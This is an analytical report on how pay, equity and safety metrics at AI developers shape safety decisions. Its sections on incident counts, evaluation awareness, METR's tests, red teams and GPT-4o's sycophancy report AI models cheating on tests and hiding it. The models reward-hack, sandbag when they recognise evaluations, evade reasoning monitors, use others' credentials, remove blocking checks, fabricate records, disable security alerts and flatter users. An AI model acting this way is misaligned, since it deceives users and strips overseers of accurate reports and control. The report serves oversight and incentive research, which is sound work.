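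The board's pay committee could override the formula. Because of the deaths, it cancelled the payment for the injury rate but kept the payment for the severity rate, so executives still received 67.4% of their target for safety. The override reduced their total bonus by about 12% of its target value. Missing the targets for cash flow and new rigs reduced it by 60%, although the accident may explain part of the cash shortfall. A year earlier, the same committee had cancelled the executives' entire bonus after deaths in four regions. Dittrick reports in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* that, after press coverage of the 2010 awards, the executives said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

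The injury rate mostly reflects common accidents, such as falls and crushed fingers. Gloves and handrails help prevent those accidents but not blowouts, so a company can lower its injury rate while the risk of an explosion grows.

Rewarding a low injury count also gives workers a reason not to report injuries. If a crew of 100 shares a bonus for each month without a recordable injury, a worker who sees a doctor about a sprained wrist costs 99 colleagues their bonus. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration warned employers in 2012 that such team bonuses can discourage reporting. In the same year, the US Government Accountability Office found little research on whether they do, though several of the experts it consulted saw a link. Transocean's letter contains no sign that its staff hid injuries, so its case is better evidence that even an honestly reported count can miss the most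 serious danger.

Incident counts depend heavily on how hard the developer looks for incidents. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times in a month and the monitors catch 20% of cases, which gives a count of 20. The developer then improves both the model and the monitors, and the next month the model misbehaves 60 times and the monitors catch 50%. The count rises to 30, although the model is safer and the developer knows more about its behaviour. With the old monitors, the count would have fallen to 12, so a team paid for a low count has a reason not to improve them.

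METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, applied similar reasoning to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI's monitoring detected relevant incidents. METR found the detection somewhat reassuring, since a company that notices such behaviour would probably notice worse. It added that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

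### Safety scores that follow capability

Developers also judge safety by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. For each of dozens of models, they combined the results on 12 capability benchmarks into a single capability score. Among chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, with 100% for a perfect match and 0% for no relation.

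Scores on two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences correlated closely with capability, at 78.7% for MT-Bench, which grades a model's answers in conversation, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so on this evidence the alignment tests were hardly distinct from capability tests. The computing power used in training predicted the alignment scores about as well as capability did. A developer could train a larger model, get a better alignment score and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

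A safety score that correlates with capability may still be accurate, since more capable models may really misread instructions less often. But a safety team paid by that score would do best by working on capability, so the score would be a bad reward even if it were accurate. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are also easy to optimise for, because they measure what people like. Ren and colleagues recommend that designers of safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with capability, but they warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

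The models in that study are now old. More recent tests of AI agents show differences in behaviour that general ability does not obviously explain. In December 2026 the company Gray Swan began publishing rates of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two Anthropic models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A rate as low as 0.8% implies that each scenario was run many times, so it is more reliable for those 25 scenarios than for new ones.

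### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities and others that act more cooperatively than they otherwise would. OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness has already affected alignment test results for its own o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025.

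The problem is growing. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in 2026.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested whether six models respected warnings when acting as agents, then looked at comparable decisions in real use. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might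 expect a model to behave better when it spots a safety test. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

A model's guess about the purpose of a test seems to matter more than whether it notices that it is being tested. Infobae reports that models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in the material, because ignoring a warning then looks like the right answer. Hsu and Arnesen supported this with an experiment. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose shifted the results strongly in opposite directions. They studied only six models, and they could match test cases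 to real ones only approximately.

Errors from evaluation awareness are systematic, so repeating the test doesn't remove them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that awareness can make a company either overestimate or underestimate how often its models will misbehave in real use. The company needs a comparison like Hsu and Arnesen's to know which error it is making.

### One model, three scores

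A test result can also depend on a scoring decision. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

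| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Only five of the 228 tasks in its collection are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

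A time horizon measures ability rather than safety, but developers and regulators use measures of ability to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a rule had required extra safeguards for models with time horizons above 100 hours, whether it applied to GPT-5.6 Sol would have depended on how cheating was scored. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how much a model cheats, which gives whoever writes them some influence over the score.

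### Red teams and checklists

A red team is a group of people or AI agents who try to make a model misbehave. Infobae reports that OpenAI's automated auditors found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. Such findings give engineers specific problems to fix, but the number of findings is a poor measure of safety. It depends on the auditors' methods, access and resources, as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes, and it doesn't show how often models misbehave this way in ordinary use. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it looked for the most worrying actions they might attempt and did not try to estimate how likely they were to have the opportunity.

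A developer that rewards a low number of findings gives staff a reason to want a weak red team, while one that pays the red team for each finding will get many trivial ones. It is more useful to have two teams work separately and estimate how many faults they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and the other finds 25, with five faults on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's faults, so its list is probably about a quarter of the total, which suggests 100 faults in all. The estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to find, and those may well be the worst ones.

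Process compliance, meaning whether staff took the required steps, is easy to check immediately, and it is usually clear who was responsible. But people can complete a step without doing it well. Transocean's 2010 bonus plan paid the maximum on one item because 98% of employees had completed training on a new business software system. That figure would have been the same if none of them had learned anything. Similarly, an AI developer can run every dangerous-capability test its policy requires while making only a weak attempt to draw those capabilities out of the model.

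### Grades from outside

Outsiders who grade developers combine many of these proxies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts judged nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a questionnaire. Experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six area scores.

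Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33, an F. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems.

Small changes in these grades mean very little. OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). In 2026 it scored 2.28 and got a C, because a C+ begins at 2.3. Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators and an expert joined the panel. Either change could account for the 0.03 drop.

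Even a large change can be ambiguous. xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65, and for the first time the company did not return the questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute says it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose and it cannot verify their claims. It also gives credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so the grade partly reflects openness and policy views. The grades are most useful for large gaps on facts that outsiders can check, such as whether a company has published a safety framework or lets independent experts test a model before release.

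The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, avoids some of this confusion by grading only disclosure. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, though the researchers had changed their criteria and added companies. A customer can learn from IBM's score of 95 how much the company publishes, but not how safe its models are.

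Evaluators with access to a company can see more than the public, but they may need the company's permission to publish what they find. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a more intensive arrangement, in which the research organisation's staff would work at OpenAI for six weeks and assess how well the company's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Grading a company on its published scores cannot check the tests in this way.

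### Leading indicators and work that can be measured

Accident records and injury rates are lagging indicators, because they count harm after it has happened. A leading indicator, such as the share of attacks that get past a filter, measures a condition that makes harm more or less likely, and a company can check it before harm occurs.

Leading indicators can be far better evidence of care than accident records. In the earlier example of a criminal who had to get past four safeguards, a careless team let the filter's miss rate rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts to get past the filter and ten succeed. That result is about 39 times as likely with a miss rate of 10% as with 20%. In the example of the two companies, evidence this strong would require more than three centuries without an accident. The test covers only one safeguard, but its result can be traced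 to the team responsible.

Patch time, the time between the report of a fault and its repair, is a convenient measure because faults are common, both dates are easy to record, and results arrive within weeks. But a team can improve its average by releasing a weak fix or classifying a serious fault as minor, so someone outside the team should repeat the original attack before recording the fault as closed.

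Monitoring coverage is the share of a model's actions that a person or an automatic system reviews. Coverage can fall unintentionally. Infobae describes an OpenAI agent that turned off security alerts because it thought a user's request not to send Slack messages included them. A developer can test the whole system by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitors report. If monitors cover 95% of activity and notice 80% of the harmful actions within it, they catch 76% of harmful actions overall. The developer needs to update this figure regularly because, as thezvi notes, OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

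Testers can measure the robustness of safeguards by attacking them. In Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, attackers hide malicious instructions in material the model has to process. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave way within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the result holds only for the attacks the testers tried, and Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warns that attackers are becoming more sophisticated. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A developer that based pay on robustness would need new attacks every year and testers who did not report to the team that built the safeguard.

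These measures are frequent, prompt and attributable enough to support some reward, but rewarding them recreates the multitask problem within safety work. A team paid for short patch times has little reason to search for new faults, because each one it finds adds another repair to be timed, while undiscovered faults don't affect its results.

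## What pay and equity at AI developers reward

The pay conditions that AI developers have disclosed mostly concern staying at the company, completing a stock market listing and raising the share price. These disclosures cover few people, because American securities law makes listed companies publish the pay of their top executives but not of their researchers. Developers could also base part of someone's pay on how well a safeguard withstands attack.

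### Anthropic

Anthropic had to describe its pay when it registered for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports two conditions on the restricted stock units that staff receive. The holder must stay at the company, usually for four years, and the registration must take effect, which is also a condition of the chief executive's units. Accountants call the second a performance condition, but it depends on a single corporate event, so it does not reward good work over bad.

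*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and that trading began the next day. Until then, everyone who held units had a reason to avoid anything that might postpone the listing, including a public dispute about safety. Staff now only have to stay to receive their units, and the units' value depends on the share price.

Most of the executives' target pay is also equity that vests over time. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic says this equity is meant to retain its leaders and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's public purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Shareholder value and this purpose coincide only to the extent that shareholders gain from responsible development.

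"Long-term" here means a few years. Chief executive Dario Amodei received 1,717,000 stock units in June 2025. The Financial Express reports that the first twelfth was due to vest in February 2026, with more vesting every quarter. If the instalments are equal, the last would vest in November 2028. A fault that surfaced in 2030 would affect the value of any shares he still held, but the award would already have vested.

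Amodei, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei (his sister), and its chief financial officer Krishna Rao also have severance agreements that speed up vesting if they lose their jobs in certain circumstances. This could protect an executive who is dismissed for blocking a release. An evaluator is more likely to need such protection, but the reported agreements cover only these three executives.

Anthropic also limits when staff can sell. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first set of results. After that, most must fix the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must wait 60 days before the first one. An employee who discovers a dangerous fault therefore can't rush to sell before the news gets out, and remains exposed to the share price for longer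 than staff at most technology companies.

None of the reported vesting conditions concerns safety. Safety could still affect pay, because a manager may give a larger grant to someone who has done good safety work, and the vesting terms would not show this.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has disclosed less about its pay. According to press reports in late 2025, its stock-based pay for the year averaged about $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 people. The average is a poor guide to any one person's incentive, but at that level a typical employee's stock award for the year could easily exceed their salary.

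In December 2025 OpenAI ended its vesting cliff, the period that new staff had to complete before any of their equity vested. It had already shortened the period from twelve months to six. The company reportedly wanted new staff to take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they received any equity. The change also reduces the equity that staff give up by leaving early. Previously, someone who resigned in their fourth month over how the company handled a safety problem would have left with none.

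Retention awards give staff a financial reason not to resign. In August 2025 OpenAI announced special payments to some research and engineering staff, in instalments over two years. Suppose a researcher with $1 million of such an award still to come objects to a launch. By resigning, the researcher would lose that money and any unvested shares, but could object and stay without losing either unless the company dismissed them.

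Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of departing staff who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. This gave former staff a financial reason to keep quiet about what they had seen. OpenAI said it had never used the provision, and it dropped it after press reports.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he held no equity in the company, and its restructuring in October 2025 did not give him any. He may still have other financial interests in its success. For example, he owned shares in Reddit when OpenAI agreed to pay for Reddit's data in 2024. Equity alone does not explain how hard a developer competes, since OpenAI has competed as hard as its rivals under a chief executive with no direct stake. No safety condition on OpenAI's equity is publicly known.

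### SpaceX, Meta and Google

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has promised Elon Musk additional shares on two conditions. The Indian newspaper Mint reports that the company's market value must reach $7.5 trillion and that SpaceX must put a million people on Mars. That market value is about four times what the company was worth when it listed in June 2026. Musk receives the shares only if SpaceX meets both conditions, so a high market value alone is not enough.

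The Mars condition shows that a board can write non-financial goals into executive pay. An outsider could also check it, at least roughly, by counting people. But a goal this distant has little influence on whether xAI releases a model next month, whereas the shares Musk already owns gain or lose value every day.

Tesla has put AI goals into Elon Musk's pay. The award shareholders approved in November 2025 includes targets of one million robots delivered, one million robotaxis in service and ten million subscriptions to Tesla's driving software. All three measure how widely Tesla deploys its AI. Microsoft links part of its executives' pay to security, which is closer to a safety goal.

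Meta's 2026 options for senior executives depend on share-price hurdles between $1,116 and $3,727. These options reward large gains, but missing a hurdle by a lot is no worse for the executive than missing it by a little. Suppose one plan would certainly take the share price to $1,000, while a riskier one has an equal chance of taking it to $1,200 or $600. The riskier plan is worth $100 a share less on average, but only that plan could clear the lowest hurdle. Executives who hold ordinary shares have less reason to prefer it, because they would also bear the losses.

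Google's listed parent company, Alphabet, reported that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was paid $10.9 million in 2025, of which $8.8 million was for personal security. By another measure, which includes changes in the value of his unvested shares, his pay was $213.9 million. Part of the stock Alphabet awarded him in 2022 depended on how its shareholder return compared with that of other large American companies. A comparison like this reduces how much an executive gains from a rising market, and it means the executive loses more when the company falls behind the others than when they all slow down together.

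Staff at Google DeepMind receive shares in its parent company, Alphabet, which also earns money from search, advertising and cloud computing. A delay that cost an independent AI developer 5% of its value might cost Alphabet 1%. An evaluator with $1 million of shares would then lose $10,000 at Alphabet, compared with $50,000 at the independent developer.

| Developer | Disclosed conditions on equity | Reported safety condition |
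|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staying, usually for four years; the listing, completed in November 2026 | None |
| OpenAI | Staying | None |
| Meta | Share-price hurdles on executive options | None |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Market value of $7.5 trillion and a million people on Mars, for Musk's award | None |
| Google | Staying; Alphabet's relative shareholder return, for part of Pichai's 2022 award | None |

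Most staff agreements are private, so a particular team's bonus could depend on safety without outsiders knowing.

### What equity does to a decision to delay

Suppose an evaluator at Anthropic asks for six more weeks of tests on a finished model, and investors respond to the delay by cutting the share price by 2%, or $1.66 from $83. The table shows how much each person's holding would lose. The holdings of the founders, the chief financial officer, directors and trustees are based on the Financial Express reports of what they receive, and the evaluator's holding is invented.

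| Person | Holding | Loss from a 2% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee | None allowed | $0 |
| Outside director | One annual award of $325,000 | $6,500 |
| Evaluator | $2 million of shares | $40,000 |
| Chief financial officer | 16.9 million options and stock units | $28 million |
| Co-founder | 243 million shares | $403 million |
| Co-founder who has given away 80% | 48.6 million shares | $81 million |

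If Rao has kept all his options and units, his loss equals more than 22 years of his salary. For an outside director whose main job is running another large company, the loss equals less than a day's pay from that job.

The tests may also prevent an accident that would hurt shareholders. Let d be the fall in the share price caused by the delay, L the fraction of the company's value that an accident would destroy, and Δp the reduction in the chance of an accident. Shareholders gain from the delay if:

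Δp × L > d

If an accident would halve a company's value and delaying a model's release for testing costs 2% of the share price, whether shareholders should want the delay depends on how much the tests reduce the risk. Tests that cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 3% are worth 1% of the share price, so shareholders would rather release the model now. Tests that cut it from 8% to 3% are worth 2.5%, so shareholders should want the delay. A bonus for each launch would not reward the delay in either case. Equity is therefore a better reward than a launch bonus when an accident would be expensive for the company.

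An evaluator with $2 million in equity and a founder with $20 billion gain from the same decisions, because the number of shares a person holds does not change which decisions raise the share price. A larger holding does make the financial result matter more relative to conscience, reputation or curiosity about what the tests would find.

The share price also leaves out harm to outsiders. At a company value of $1.5 trillion, the delay in the first case costs shareholders $30 billion and saves them $15 billion on average. If the accident would also cost other people $1 trillion, the tests save those people $20 billion on average, bringing the total saving to $35 billion. Society as a whole gains from the delay, but anyone guided by the share price will oppose it.

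An employee's plans to sell shares can also change whether they gain from delaying a release for tests. In the second case, the tests are worth 2.5%. Suppose an employee will sell 45% of their shares before any accident could happen, to buyers who don't know about the fault. The tests then protect only the remaining 55%, so they are worth about 1.4% to the employee. The delay still costs 2%, so this employee does better if the company releases the model now. Anthropic's rules will allow many staff to sell 45% of their shares by the time the company has published its first results.

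These examples assume that everyone can predict the market's response. Anthropic's shares fell by 8.5% on their second day of trading, so staff would struggle to detect a 2% effect afterwards. Investors might also welcome a delay as a sign of care. But staff act on what they expect to happen to the price, and after years of working towards releases they may assume that a delay will lower it.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic also has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It must pay $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027, or about $8 billion every six weeks. Many of the contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the machines. A six-week delay would not threaten its survival, because its older models would keep earning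 money and it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing. But the commitments make a long pause much more expensive.

Investors can also tie their funding to targets. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue. If it does, a delay that lowers revenue could reduce the money available for the next model, even if no employee's pay depends on revenue.

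### Shares pledged to charity

Some people at Anthropic plan to give away much of what they would gain. About half of the staff take part in its donation programme. Canelakes reports that the company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees.

A pledge reduces an employee's personal gain from a higher share price, but it doesn't necessarily reduce their interest in one. Let q be the fraction of shares pledged, n the number of shares the company adds for each, and a the value the employee places on a dollar for charity compared with a dollar kept. For every share originally held, a $1 rise in the price is then worth:

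(1 − q) + a × q × (1 + n)

For a longer-serving employee who pledges half of their shares and values a dollar for charity at 25 cents, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 4 = 1. This employee cares exactly as much about the share price as before the pledge. An employee who values charity more has a stronger reason than before to want a high price, even if the donation will pay for AI safety research.

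The seven co-founders have each pledged 80% of their equity. Without any matching shares, a founder who values a dollar given to charity as much as 25 cents of their own would keep 40% of their original incentive to raise the share price. But the registration document describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so a founder who withdrew theirs would regain the full incentive. The founders have also not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

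Anthropic is issuing employees other than the founders a class of shares that carries votes on certain limited matters but no right to profits. As thezvi reads the terms, these votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares that staff have pledged to charity. This reduces the influence of staff who pledge nothing and favours early employees, who have more shares to pledge.

Anthropic has put another 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund that it owns. The board may add a further 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If the baseline is the $83 listing price, as has been reported, the board could first add shares at a price of about $124.50. People who run the fund or hope to benefit from it therefore also have a reason to want a high share price, although their purposes may be unselfish.

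### Caps, public benefit duties and trusts

A company can limit what investors receive, widen what directors must consider, or change who chooses the directors. All three affect who sets the company's goals, and a company can do any of them without changing its employees' equity.

From 2019, OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Below the cap, an extra dollar of profit was as attractive to these investors as in an ordinary company. Once they reached it, they would have gained nothing from a further rise in the company's value, but reaching it would have required enormous success. OpenAI removed the caps in its restructuring of October 2025, which left the nonprofit with about 26% of the company and the right to appoint its directors.

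The balancing duty of a public benefit corporation legally protects directors who delay a profitable model, but it doesn't require them to delay any particular one. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and at a listed company as large as Anthropic, those suing must together own shares worth at least $2 million. People harmed by a model can't sue this way unless they own enough shares.

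OpenAI accepted a stricter duty when it restructured. It agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. But the duty applies only if someone classifies a decision as a safety or security question, and an executive could present a decision about three more weeks of tests as a scheduling matter.

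The trustees of Anthropic's trust choose most of the company's directors and have no financial interest in its performance. Each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash, and the chair gets another $25,000. The Financial Express reports that their pay cannot depend on Anthropic's profits or actions, and that they cannot buy or hold its shares. The delay in the earlier example would therefore not cost them any money.

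Anthropic made its trustees financially neutral, but they do not decide on releases. They elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Outside directors receive a basic package of $100,000 in cash and $325,000 in stock each year, so about three-quarters of it depends on the share price. The amounts are small for people with successful careers elsewhere, but they still give the directors a financial stake in the company.

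Fixed pay removes one reason for trustees to ignore an evaluator's warning, but it does not help them judge whether the warning is right. Of the four trustees in office in October 2026, one had led a global health organisation, one had run a security think tank, one had chaired the Federal Reserve and one had studied the expansion of the universe. Thezvi considers the trust good at corporate governance but doubts that it is an AI safety body.

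The founders' voting power is also separate from their wealth. Their special share lets them keep 50.1% of the general vote even if they give away nearly all their other shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). It expires once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. While it lasts, public shareholders can't vote the founders out for sacrificing profit or for neglecting safety.

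A board can have the legal power to put its mission first and still depend on staff who own equity. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. His dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many employees were loyal to Altman or angry that the board had explained so little, so it is unclear how much the money mattered. But the episode shows that the right to appoint and dismiss executives gives a board little power if most of the staff can leave together.

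### Staff who act against their equity

People do not always follow their financial interests. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, although slower development could reduce the value of their shares. That same year, an Anthropic researcher resigned before his equity had vested.

The letter is weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests. One more signature hardly changes a company's share price, so an employee loses almost no money by signing, although it may annoy a manager. Staff can also support an industry-wide slowdown because their own company would not fall behind. A staff vote to delay their own company's next model while rivals release theirs would be stronger evidence.

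Employees who resign give up their unvested equity. Someone who leaves one year into a $4 million award that vests evenly over four years loses $3 million. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him equity worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take the equity, but he did not know it would when he refused. His refusal shows that equity does not determine what everyone does.

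Equity can change the balance of views at a company without changing anyone's mind, because it affects who joins and who stays. Suppose 30 of 100 employees would support a delay to finish safety tests. If ten of them resign in protest and nobody else leaves, support falls from 30% to 22%. If the company then hires ten people who are attracted mainly by its shares, and none of them supports the delay, support falls to 20%. Vesting adds to this sorting because employees who value the money most have the strongest reason to stay until their shares vest.

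The people who approve releases are also few and hold far more equity than most of those who sign letters. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. Its outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, but the company has not disclosed how they are divided among employees. Comparing how people with large and small holdings judged the same release would better test how equity affects judgment, but no AI developer has published such a comparison.

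Some of the people with the most to lose financially from delays have also argued for caution. Dario Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, two months before the listing. On the day trading began, he promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. He may well mean it, but nobody at Anthropic is known to lose an award if the company breaks that promise. Amodei's own shares, before any donations, lose about $200 million in value for every 1% that a delay takes off the price.

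## Launch decisions, benchmarks and careers

A founder with billions of dollars in shares has an obvious interest in when a model is released. Most of the people who build and test the model have more immediate rewards, such as meeting a usage target, placing high in a public ranking, or getting promoted, and they can also lose their jobs. The table gives one way each of these can change a decision about a model.

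| Reward or penalty | Possible effect on a decision |
|---|---|
| Usage target | The team releases the version that brings most users back |
| Benchmark rank | The team tries many versions and announces the highest score |
| Computing power | Research that gets fewer chips finishes after the release it should have informed |
| Promotion | Staff prefer projects that will show results before their next review |
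| Standing among colleagues | Managers listen to an objection from someone they admire |
| Dismissal | Staff who fear it report fewer problems, or report them to fewer people |

Companies have to disclose executives' pay but not these rewards. Outsiders learn about them from companies' accounts of what went wrong, from journalists and from former staff. Much of this material is about OpenAI.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

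In its early years, OpenAI valued demonstrations that impressed people, such as its image generator DALL-E, but that changed with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to count how often people used the chatbot. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that some colleagues asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

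That month OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the company scores them with several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had limited sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them.

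Suppose, for example, that a user asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer gets 8 points from the primary signal and 6 from users' ratings, while a flattering one gets 5 and 10. If the ratings carry 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, at 7.6 to 6. If they carry 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.5 to 7, and training makes flattery more common.

Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to small groups of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

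The A/B tests were a poor check on the new training signal because they relied on much the same evidence. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would score well on both the signal and the tests. Results from OpenAI's other behaviour tests also looked good, but none of those used in the release decision measured sycophancy. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for deception and made-up facts, but used them mainly to track progress.

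The remaining check was what staff called a vibe check, in which experienced people talk to the model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some said the model "felt" slightly off and some worried about its tone. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. In either account, OpenAI knew before the launch that some of its experts were uneasy.

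OpenAI decided that good results from tests and users outweighed the testers' impressions. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise, and by Sunday OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began withdrawing the update, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published that week, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback.

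When OpenAI withdrew the update, it restored a version from March known as GG. Altman had said publicly that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, so GG was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI kept it because reverting to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### The new release rule and the old target

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said that behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, could now block a launch. It promised to act on testers' judgement or rough proxies even when A/B tests looked good, and it added tests for sycophancy to the release process. This is close to the launch gate described earlier, since popularity with users can no longer make up for a bad finding. However, someone must still decide whether an unmeasured problem is serious enough to block a launch.

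The usage target also remained. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, flattered users less, and outside researchers found it safer for people in distress. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

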